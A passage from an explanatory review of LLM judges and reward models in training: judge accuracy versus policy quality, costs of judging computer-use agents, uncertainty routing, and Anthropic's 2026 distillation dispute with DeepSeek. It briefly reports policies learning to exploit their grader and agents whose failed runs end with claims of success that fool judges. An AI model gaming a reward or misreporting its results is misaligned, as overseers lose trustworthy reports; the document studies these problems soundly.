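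The reference evaluator then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues used these labels to train two smaller judges at each size. One gave only a verdict and was trained with supervised fine-tuning. The other reasoned first and was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The reasoning judge matched the reference evaluator's labels more often at every size.

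The training method mattered a great deal for the reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues compared four versions of the 4-billion-parameter one:

| Training of the 4B reasoning judge | Agreement with the reference evaluator |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own reasoning, selected by verdict | 60.7% |
| Imitating reasoning from Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels | 83.2% |

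The labels helped far more here than a stronger model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning on labels added 23.2 points without any example reasoning, while distillation from a model eight times larger added 4.7. The reference evaluator doesn't write reasoning, so the larger model's reasoning can't have come from it and may have reflected little of this forum's tastes.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt and the judge compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped the pair if the verdicts contradicted each other, and otherwise trained the policy on it with direct preference optimisation. The reference evaluator compared stories from different stages of training and different policies, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. These are Bradley-Terry scores on a larger scale, where a lead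 of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

The judges without reasoning trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows how far the best version of their policy was ahead of the best version trained by a reasoning judge:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead without reasoning (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
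| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the sample of comparisons, and each row is based on a single training run per judge. The policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the others.

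The problem that Wang and colleagues identified can't explain this result, because direct preference optimisation learns from the verdicts themselves without converting them into scores.

Raychev and colleagues ran another test, keeping the judge's format and training method the same. They saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3%. This is cleaner evidence that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy, although it again depends on single runs.

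A larger judge still helped. For a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a non-reasoning judge, increasing the judge's size from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. A developer can therefore gain from using a judge larger than the policy, but can't choose between judges by accuracy alone.

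### How much depends on the reference evaluator

Raychev and colleagues point out that the judges they compared differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself does harm.

The reference evaluator is another possible source of bias. Like the judges that did best, it came from the Qwen3 family and gave verdicts without reasoning. If models that answer without reasoning share certain preferences, the reference evaluator would favour policies trained to satisfy those preferences. Raychev and colleagues had the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 compare the policies' stories in two of the settings. It preferred the policy trained without reasoning in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%), which is too close to even to confirm the advantage. This model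 also belongs to the Qwen3 family and answers without reasoning, so it could have the same bias.

A high rating didn't guarantee varied writing either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained without reasoning began with the same line.

An earlier experiment with a different reference evaluator had the opposite result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges on scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Afterward, the judges with and without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally often. But gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained by reasoning judges much higher, partly because those policies had learned to exploit it. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a higher-rated policy than a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning.

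Both studies found a large difference between policies, which accuracy on fixed pairs had failed to predict, but a different format did better in each. In both, the winning judges had the same format as the reference evaluator, as would be expected if judges and evaluators with the same format share preferences. Two studies can't establish a pattern, though, especially as they also used different tasks and training algorithms.

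The reasoning judges were also trained differently. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. When they skipped the imitation, the judges were much less useful for training policies. Raychev and colleagues used only reinforcement learning. Learning from a stronger model's reasoning may therefore make a judge more useful for training policies even when it adds little to the judge's accuracy. Testing this would require adding the imitation stage to Raychev and colleagues' recipe and having people judge the resulting stories.

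### Why some errors matter more than others

Pairwise accuracy counts every error equally, but errors on different pairs affect training differently. Raychev and colleagues show this for direct preference optimisation. Let Δ measure how much more the policy favours the better story over the worse one than the original model did. The loss is −ln σ(βΔ) if the label is right and −ln σ(−βΔ) if it is wrong, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is a constant. The gradients of the two losses, which determine how training changes the policy, differ by β times the gradient of Δ, which varies from pair to pair. Two judges that make the same number of errors can therefore push the policy in different directions. The relevant pairs are also the ones the policy writes, which are not in the test.

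Shang and colleagues prove that some errors by the judge can help. In their simplified model of reinforcement learning, an answer's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.80. The best answer's probability grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018, and the mediocre answer's at 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16, almost nine times as fast. The policy can settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it. If the judge wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer would become more likely.

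Other errors, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes, make little difference. Shang and colleagues therefore devised a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes about rejected answers that score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement also stayed below 0.4.

The spread of a reward model's scores matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that the variance of the scores given to a policy's own answers correlated strongly with the policy's improvement, while accuracy alone sometimes didn't. If a judge ranks every answer correctly but gives them almost the same score, the policy has little to learn from.

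A judge's accuracy at ranking answers makes no difference when the answers are all right or all wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company FuturixAI, used each of two judges to train a small policy on mathematics problems. Both judges were built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, but one was FuturixAI's own product and had extra training in making decisions. When only one of eight answers was correct, the product ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the other judge. Yet the policy trained with the product solved 76.8% of test problems and the other policy solved 75.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, so better ranking could help with only the remaining 43%. There was also little left to gain, since a policy trained with the answer key reached 76.9%.

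## What a strong judge costs, and calling it only for uncertain comparisons

The best ranking method in *RRC* needed 512 judge calls per prompt, and when the judge is someone else's model, the developer pays for each call. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of judging computer-use agents, models that operate a computer or phone by reading the screen, clicking and typing.

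### The bill for one training run

An agent's run consists of an instruction and up to a hundred steps, each with a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action. The judge decides whether the agent completed the task. Sun and colleagues collected 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Most of the 284 runs in the hard subset come from those disagreements. The human work took about 800 hours, which is why developers use models to judge runs.

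Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges, giving each the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, scoring 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard subset. GPT-5.5 scored 89.5% and 67.3%. At May 2026 list prices, judging the full set once cost about $100 with Opus 4.8 (a more detailed table gives $86.04) and $45 with GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge under $3, scored 57.0% on the hard subset.

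Accuracy on the hard subset is misleading by itself, because 70% of its runs are failures. A judge that always answered "fail" would do as well as Opus 4.8. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes recognised and the share of failures caught, would give that judge only 50%. The last four columns show results on the hard subset:

| Judge | Cost of full set | Full-set accuracy | Hard accuracy | Successes recognised | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy |
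|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.17 | 86.1 | 56.3 | 79.1 | 46.5 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0 | 57.0 | 86.0 | 44.4 | 65.2 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1 | 60.2 | 66.3 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $1.36 | 76.7 | 39.4 | 97.7 | 14.1 | 55.9 |

Most judges, especially the cheap ones, are too lenient. Across all the judges, two-thirds of the errors came from accepting an unfinished task. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of what it had done, so they could easily miss a failed run that ended with a claim of success. Removing the agent's text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while showing the judge a different selection of screenshots changed it by less than half a point.

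Reinforcement learning multiplies the cost of judging because every attempt needs a verdict. Sun and colleagues give the example of a modest training run with 200 updates, each using 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task. That run needs 51,200 verdicts, about fifty times as many as the full test set. They estimate that these verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5, and most projects need several such runs.

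Sun and colleagues' alternative is OS-Shepherd, an open reward model in two sizes that would cost about $68 to run for the same 51,200 verdicts. To build it, they had several strong judges label a large collection of runs and kept only those on which almost all the judges agreed. They trained Qwen3.5 models to imitate the judges' reasoning and verdicts, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that looked like successes. Training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 76.7% to 86.1% on the full set and from 39.4% to 60.2% on the hard subset. The 35-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher on the hard subset, at 62.7%, and slightly lower on the full set.

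Sun and colleagues' claim that OS-Shepherd-9B leads every similarly priced judge on the hard subset holds for plain accuracy but not for balanced accuracy, on which Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini both score higher. OS-Shepherd catches more failures than they do but also rejects more successes. This may still be preferable in training, where accepting a failed run rewards the agent for failing. But Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed runs and did not train an agent with OS-Shepherd, so they did not test this.

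The low price also excludes the cost of the labels. The collection started from 321,631 verdicts by strong judges, which would cost about $14,000 at GPT-5.5's average price per verdict. That is as much as six of the training runs in the example. Sun and colleagues released the model and its training data, so other developers don't have to pay for these labels again.

### Running the judge on one's own hardware

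Developers can avoid paying per call by using labelling programs, as Huang and colleagues did, or by running an open judge themselves. An open judge still needs hardware, and Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

Wang and colleagues trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. A program checked the final answer, but ordinary GRPO gives every search in a successful attempt the same credit, including the useless ones. So they had gpt-oss-120b judge whether each search found new and relevant information and whether the reasoning behind it was sound. In successful attempts, only searches that met both conditions received credit. The judge agreed with a human annotator on about 95% of 97 searches.

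Training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs without the judge, and 11.7 hours on five GPUs with it, one of them reserved for the judge. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 33% increase in training time. Counting the extra GPU, total use rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5 GPU-hours. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, takes little compute to run for its size because it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token.

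In return, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on 400 difficult questions rose from 29.9% to 31.4%, or six more correct answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 21.0% to 22.3%. Both gains are small enough that another training run could give a different result.

### Asking the same judge several times

A developer can also spend more on each comparison by asking the judge for several verdicts. Lail and Markham (2026) tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using RewardBench 2 without its ties domain. The judge scored each item's four answers separately from 1 to 10, and got the item right only if the correct answer scored higher than all the others.

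Scoring each answer once with GPT-5.4 gave 71.7% accuracy, and averaging eight scores gave 81.5%. Eight scores cost five times as much as one, rather than eight times, because the provider charged for reading the prompt only once. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of the gain.

Much of the improvement came from breaking ties. With a single whole-number score per answer, 20.4% of items ended in a tie, which counted as an error. Averaging eight scores reduced this to 4.5%. Whole-number ratings were probably too coarse to separate similar answers, as in Ye and colleagues' test of Command R+.

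Smaller models did as well for much less. The table gives costs relative to one score per answer from GPT-5.4. The criterion is one sentence added to the prompt, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning is valid:

| Judge | Scores per answer | Criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | no | 71.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | no | 81.5 | 5.0 |
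| GPT-5.4 | 8 | yes | 83.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | no | 79.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | yes | 81.5 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | no | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | yes | 85.8 | 1.3 |

Lail and Markham chose each item's criterion based on its test category, but in training a developer would first have to work out each prompt's category. Lail and Markham also turned off the models' reasoning, although reasoning could also reduce this noise. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1%, including the ties domain, with only one forward pass per answer.

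Repeated judging helped much less with computer-use agents. Sun and colleagues found that judging the same run again with the same judge changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, yet a majority vote among the three best judges beat the best single judge by only about a point. Their judges answered "success" or "fail", so there were no ties to break, and different judges tended to make the same mistakes. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the runs, but voting doesn't identify which one.

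### Why a scalar score has no clear uncertainty

If a cheap reward model is right about most comparisons, a developer can save money by paying for a strong judge only on the rest. This approach, called routing, requires a way to tell which comparisons the reward model is likely to get wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model is badly suited to this.

A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and see how much they disagree. But preference data leaves a constant in the scores undetermined, so two scalar models can give an answer very different scores and still agree exactly about every comparison. A difference between their scores may therefore not indicate any uncertainty about which answer is better.

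The constant doesn't affect the gap between two scores, so Xu and colleagues trained a pairwise model, which takes both answers as input and outputs the gap directly. It classifies which answer people preferred, and researchers have well-established ways to measure a classifier's uncertainty.

A pairwise model can be uncertain for two reasons. The answers may be about equally good, in which case people would also disagree and a stronger judge adds little. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, and a stronger judge may well be more accurate. A gap near zero is a sign of the first kind of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues wanted to send the judge only pairs with the second kind, so they needed a separate measure of how unfamiliar a pair is.

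### Measuring distance from the training data

They used a method called a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), which needs only one model and one forward pass per pair. It works in four steps:

1. The network reads the prompt and both answers, and represents them as a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A fixed layer with random weights turns this list into 4,096 features, φ. A trained layer then computes a raw gap, g, from the features.
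3. After training, the network reads all the training pairs once more. From their features it computes a matrix, Σ, that records which combinations of features the training data covered well.
4. For a new pair, the model computes its uncertainty, u, and divides the raw gap by it.

The formulas for the last step are:

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)  and  gap = g / u

The term φᵀΣφ is close to zero when the new pair's features are similar to those of many training pairs, and grows as they become less similar. The constant λ, which Xu and colleagues set to 10, controls how strongly the term affects u. If the term is 0.05, u is √1.5, or about 1.22. If it is 0.10, u is √2, or about 1.41. With a threshold of 1.35, only the second pair would go to the judge.

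Dividing by u also shrinks the gaps of unfamiliar pairs, so a pair just below the threshold influences the policy somewhat less than a familiar pair with the same raw gap.

Xu and colleagues trained the model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human-labelled pairs. Adding the uncertainty measure changed its accuracy by less than one point on each test. As intended, uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on the dataset used for training, and the model was wrong more often on pairs with higher uncertainty.

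### How a verdict enters the policy update

The reward model compares every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt. If its uncertainty about a pair is above the threshold, Xu and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1's verdict instead, recording it as a score gap of 2 or −2, or 0 for a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2 means an 88% probability that the first answer is better, so the update allows for the judge being wrong.

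An answer's advantage, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely, is its average gap over the other answers. Suppose the policy writes three answers and the threshold is 1.30:

| Comparison | Uncertainty | Reward model's gap | Gap used in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B over C | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A over C | 1.4 | 0.8 | −2 (the judge prefers C) |

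The advantages are:

- A: (0.6 − 2) / 2 = −0.7
- B: (−0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = −0.1
- C: (−0.4 + 2) / 2 = 0.8

With the reward model alone, the advantages would have been 0.7 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.6 for C. A single verdict reversed the updates for A and C, because a gap of 2 is much larger than the reward model's gaps. If the judge had declared a tie, the advantages would have been 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2.

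The verdict also creates a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method in *RRC* would remove such a cycle before computing rewards, but Xu and colleagues average the contradictory gaps.

### Accuracy against the share of calls

To test the uncertainty measure, Xu and colleagues compared it with random routing, which sent the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 but picked them by chance:

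| Test | Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| | all | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| | all | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Sending only uncertain comparisons to the judge achieved 86% of the improvement the judge could provide on RewardBench, with 42.5% of the calls, and 69% on RM-Bench, with 44.1% of the calls. Random routing achieved 36% and 45%, roughly in line with the share of calls.

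Routing was less effective where the reward model was weakest. On RM-Bench's hard level, it raised accuracy from 44.9% to 65.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 78.9%. Many of the remaining errors must therefore be on pairs that resemble the reward model's training data. A preference for elaborate answers could cause such errors, since a reward model can learn it from that data and apply it confidently to similar pairs.

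The most uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs to the judge took 540 seconds, compared with 361 seconds for the same share of random pairs. Uncertainty routing still gave more accuracy for the time. Routing only 9.2% of the pairs took 245 seconds and reached 89.2% accuracy, more than random routing reached in 541 seconds.

### Small gains for the policy

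Xu and colleagues then trained a policy, also built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different thresholds. It wrote four answers to each of 19,456 UltraFeedback prompts. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates are adjusted for length:

| Scoring during training | Share of calls | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.5 | 22.31 | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1 | 25.40 | 7.65 |
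| Uncertainty routing | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.28 | 7.65 |
| | 9.0% | 28.9 | 26.34 | 7.63 |
| | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.45 | 7.71 |
| Random routing | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.70 | 7.71 |
| | 9.3% | 27.7 | 25.14 | 7.41 |
| | 17.5% | 28.5 | 25.98 | 7.45 |

The reward model alone raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 3.6 points, and sending 18.3% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 added another 1.7. The 95% intervals on these win rates extend about two points each way, so the extra gain could be chance. Sending a random 6.4% of comparisons to the judge did 1.6 points worse than using no judge, which also suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. Uncertainty routing beat random routing in all three matched pairs on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, which is better evidence for it than the 1.7-point gain.

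GPT-4.1 graded Arena-Hard and versions of GPT-4 Turbo graded the other two tests, so part of the gain may come from preferences these models share with DeepSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues also didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every comparison, so we don't know how much of the possible gain routing captured.

The saving in time is much clearer. With six pairs per prompt, the training run contained 116,736 comparisons. The service that hosted DeepSeek-R1 accepted 200 requests a minute, so judging all the comparisons would have taken at least 9.7 hours. The run that sent 18.3% of them to the judge needed about 1.8 hours for its 21,363 calls, and the run that sent 6.6% needed 38 minutes for its 7,668. A higher limit would shorten all these times but wouldn't reduce the number of paid calls.

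A developer can't easily predict the number of calls to the judge from a benchmark. With a threshold of 1.30, 42.5% of RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs went to the judge, but only 9.0% of the comparisons in policy training did. The policy's answers were evidently more similar to the reward model's training data than the benchmark pairs were. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep the number of calls within a limit.

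### When routing did not pay

Lail and Markham also tried routing and advise against it. GPT-5.4 mini scored each answer eight times, and answers whose scores varied a lot went to the full GPT-5.4. But the variation was a weak sign of error. Given one item that the judge got wrong and one that it got right, the wrong one would have the more varied scores about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

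One version of this routing reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times that baseline. The routed result comes from only about 340 test items and has a margin of error of almost five points, but the other versions tested did no better for their cost.

Lail and Markham's results probably differ from Xu and colleagues' for several reasons. Xu and colleagues' judge was 20 points more accurate than their reward model on RM-Bench, so each well-chosen call could help a lot. Lail and Markham's larger model, the full GPT-5.4, was only 2.3 points more accurate than GPT-5.4 mini when each scored every answer eight times. Lail and Markham also replaced the scores of single answers, which often left the winner among the four unchanged, while Xu and colleagues replaced the verdict on a whole comparison. Finally, scoring each answer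 eight times with GPT-5.4 mini cost more than the single-score baseline even before any answer went to the larger model.

### One model that decides when to reason

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, from March 2026, applies routing without an external judge. A single model first gives a quick verdict, then writes out its reasoning only if its confidence is low. This avoids the price of an external judge and any contract that limits its use.

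The model gives its quick verdict as its first token, either A or B, and is trained with a Bradley-Terry loss on the probabilities of these two tokens. To make the model reason, the developer adds the word "tie" to the prompt, as if the model had failed to decide. Reinforcement learning then rewards reasoning that ends in the correct verdict. Because the prompt is otherwise the same, the model can reuse the computation from its quick verdict.

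The model reasons only if two measures of confidence are both below their thresholds. The first is the difference between the probabilities of A and B. The second falls when the model gives more probability to tokens other than A and B. Each threshold is the measure's average value on training pairs for which the quick verdict was correct.

Neither measure separates close calls from unfamiliar pairs, as Xu and colleagues tried to do. The model may therefore spend hundreds of tokens on two answers that are about equally good. The table shows the results for the version built from Qwen3-8B, next to Xu and colleagues' router and DeepSeek-R1:

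| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdicts only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Reasoning on every item | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Reasoning when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 |
| Xu and colleagues' router | 91.6 | 81.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 on every pair | 92.3 | 88.1 | – |

A model that reasoned only when unsure was about as accurate as one that reasoned on every item, and it used 22.5% fewer tokens on average. It used 39.1% fewer on RewardBench but only 6.2% fewer on JudgeBench, where most items are hard. The average time per item fell from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds on one GPU. A quick verdict without reasoning takes about 0.12 seconds, so this approach is still far slower than a scalar model.

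The hybrid beat Xu and colleagues' router by six points on RM-Bench, but this doesn't show that its confidence measures are better. The hybrid started from a newer model, was trained on about three times as many pairs, and reasoned on 61% of items, while the router sent 44% of RM-Bench pairs to its judge. More importantly, the hybrid almost equalled DeepSeek-R1, the router's judge, on both tests, though it has only 8 billion parameters and a developer can run it on one GPU.

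This level of accuracy may not require reasoning either. The scalar version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built from Qwen3-8B averaged 83.2% over the three tests, close to the hybrid's 84.3%. The version built from Llama scored higher than the hybrid on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

The hybrid rarely missed an error that reasoning would have corrected. It settled 5,687 of 14,632 verdicts without reasoning. Of these, 214 were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64. The hybrid lost more accuracy when reasoning replaced a correct quick verdict with a wrong one. On JudgeBench, the quick verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong for 18.1% of items, so reasoning more often would not always help. Always choosing the better of the two verdicts would have raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 73.0% to 90.3%. Some of that gain is unattainable, because even two independent random guesses between two answers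 include the right one 75% of the time.

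## Who may use a frontier model as a judge: Anthropic's complaint against DeepSeek

A developer who can afford a strong judge may still not be allowed to train with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their services to build competing models, and developers in some countries can't buy access at all. These rules became part of an international dispute in 2026, after Anthropic accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Claude as a reward model, among other things.

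### What Anthropic alleged

Anthropic made the accusation on February 23 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 of these (just under 1%) to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and more than 13 million to MiniMax.

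According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests drew out Claude's reasoning, and others had Claude rewrite answers on politically sensitive subjects to suit Chinese censorship. A third group had Claude score answers against a rubric, or list of criteria, which Anthropic said made Claude work as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were grading tasks, or which DeepSeek model they helped to train.

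Anthropic said it had identified each developer with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at the company. Anthropic described this evidence but didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check it. The evidence is also mainly about who sent the requests. Anthropic could see that a prompt asked for a grade, but not what DeepSeek did with the grade.

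DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Reuters reported in Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*.

### How much 150,000 exchanges could do

Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 samples would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. Lambert also thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had scored answers live during a training run, because DeepSeek's access was spread so widely. By contrast, Lambert estimated Moonshot and MiniMax's exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the set of example answers used for Olmo 3.

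A later post by Lambert, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, adds that frontier models are messy and too expensive as graders in reinforcement learning. Lambert guessed that DeepSeek used its samples to start off an internal model or run a small experiment.

If all 150,000 exchanges had been verdicts, they would have covered about three of the modest agent-training runs that Sun and colleagues described, at 51,200 verdicts each. That is very little live scoring for a leading developer. But 150,000 verdicts would be plenty for training a reward model, since Wang and colleagues needed only 40,500 pairs to train theirs for *RRC*. Anthropic's account doesn't show whether DeepSeek was using the exchanges for live scoring or to train a reward model.

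In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj also doubted that the exchanges mattered much, pointing out that DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers despite having far fewer exchanges than the other two. DeepSeek's use of Claude may have been closer to common practice, which Elon Musk described when he testified in court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

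### Theft or breach of contract

Sokhansanj treats both training on a frontier model's answers and using the model as a judge in reinforcement learning as distillation. In Sokhansanj's view, distillation often breaks the provider's terms but isn't theft. Copyright protects an AI output only if a person contributed enough to it, and trade-secret law is a poor fit for text that any customer can obtain. A grade from 1 to 10 seems especially unlikely to qualify for either protection. Breaking terms of service isn't generally a computer crime in the United States, although using false identities to get around a ban could be.

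Others want a tougher response. Just Security, a legal and policy site, published an article urging the US government to use its existing legal powers in stages. It quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributed part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to "theft via distillation". If breaking the terms is only a breach of contract, an ordinary developer would likely face a closed account and perhaps a civil suit, while theft could bring criminal charges.

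### The US advisory and the Chinese government's replies

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

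The advisory adds little to the claim that DeepSeek used Claude as a judge. It lists nine capabilities that DeepSeek extracted, including legal tasks, creative writing and agentic functions, but not grading. For Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax it does list reinforcement learning, which could include judging.

Some of its details are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek used several US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on it. Neither point disproves the general accusation, but both call for caution about which models were used to train which.

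Chinese officials denied the accusations and defended distillation. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread among developers in both countries, according to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September the ministry called the US claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

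Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the Foreign Ministry had not addressed any of the claims about individual companies and that, as far as was publicly known, the companies hadn't either.

### Anthropic's defences and their effect on other customers

On October 12, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures had cut the data that distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure refers to reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show whether fewer people are using Claude as an unauthorised grader. A grader's verdict is useful without the hidden reasoning behind it.

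Anthropic concentrates on reasoning because it is the most valuable part to copy. In its own tests, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on a Chinese business news site, gives these figures and says that Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

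Legitimate developers are affected too. They receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which their software sends back with the next message. Anthropic explains in *Preserved thinking* that the service now returns an error if the software has altered the earlier conversation. The rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Developers may need to rewrite programs that shorten old messages or change tools partway through a conversation. They can have the affected blocks removed instead, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes.

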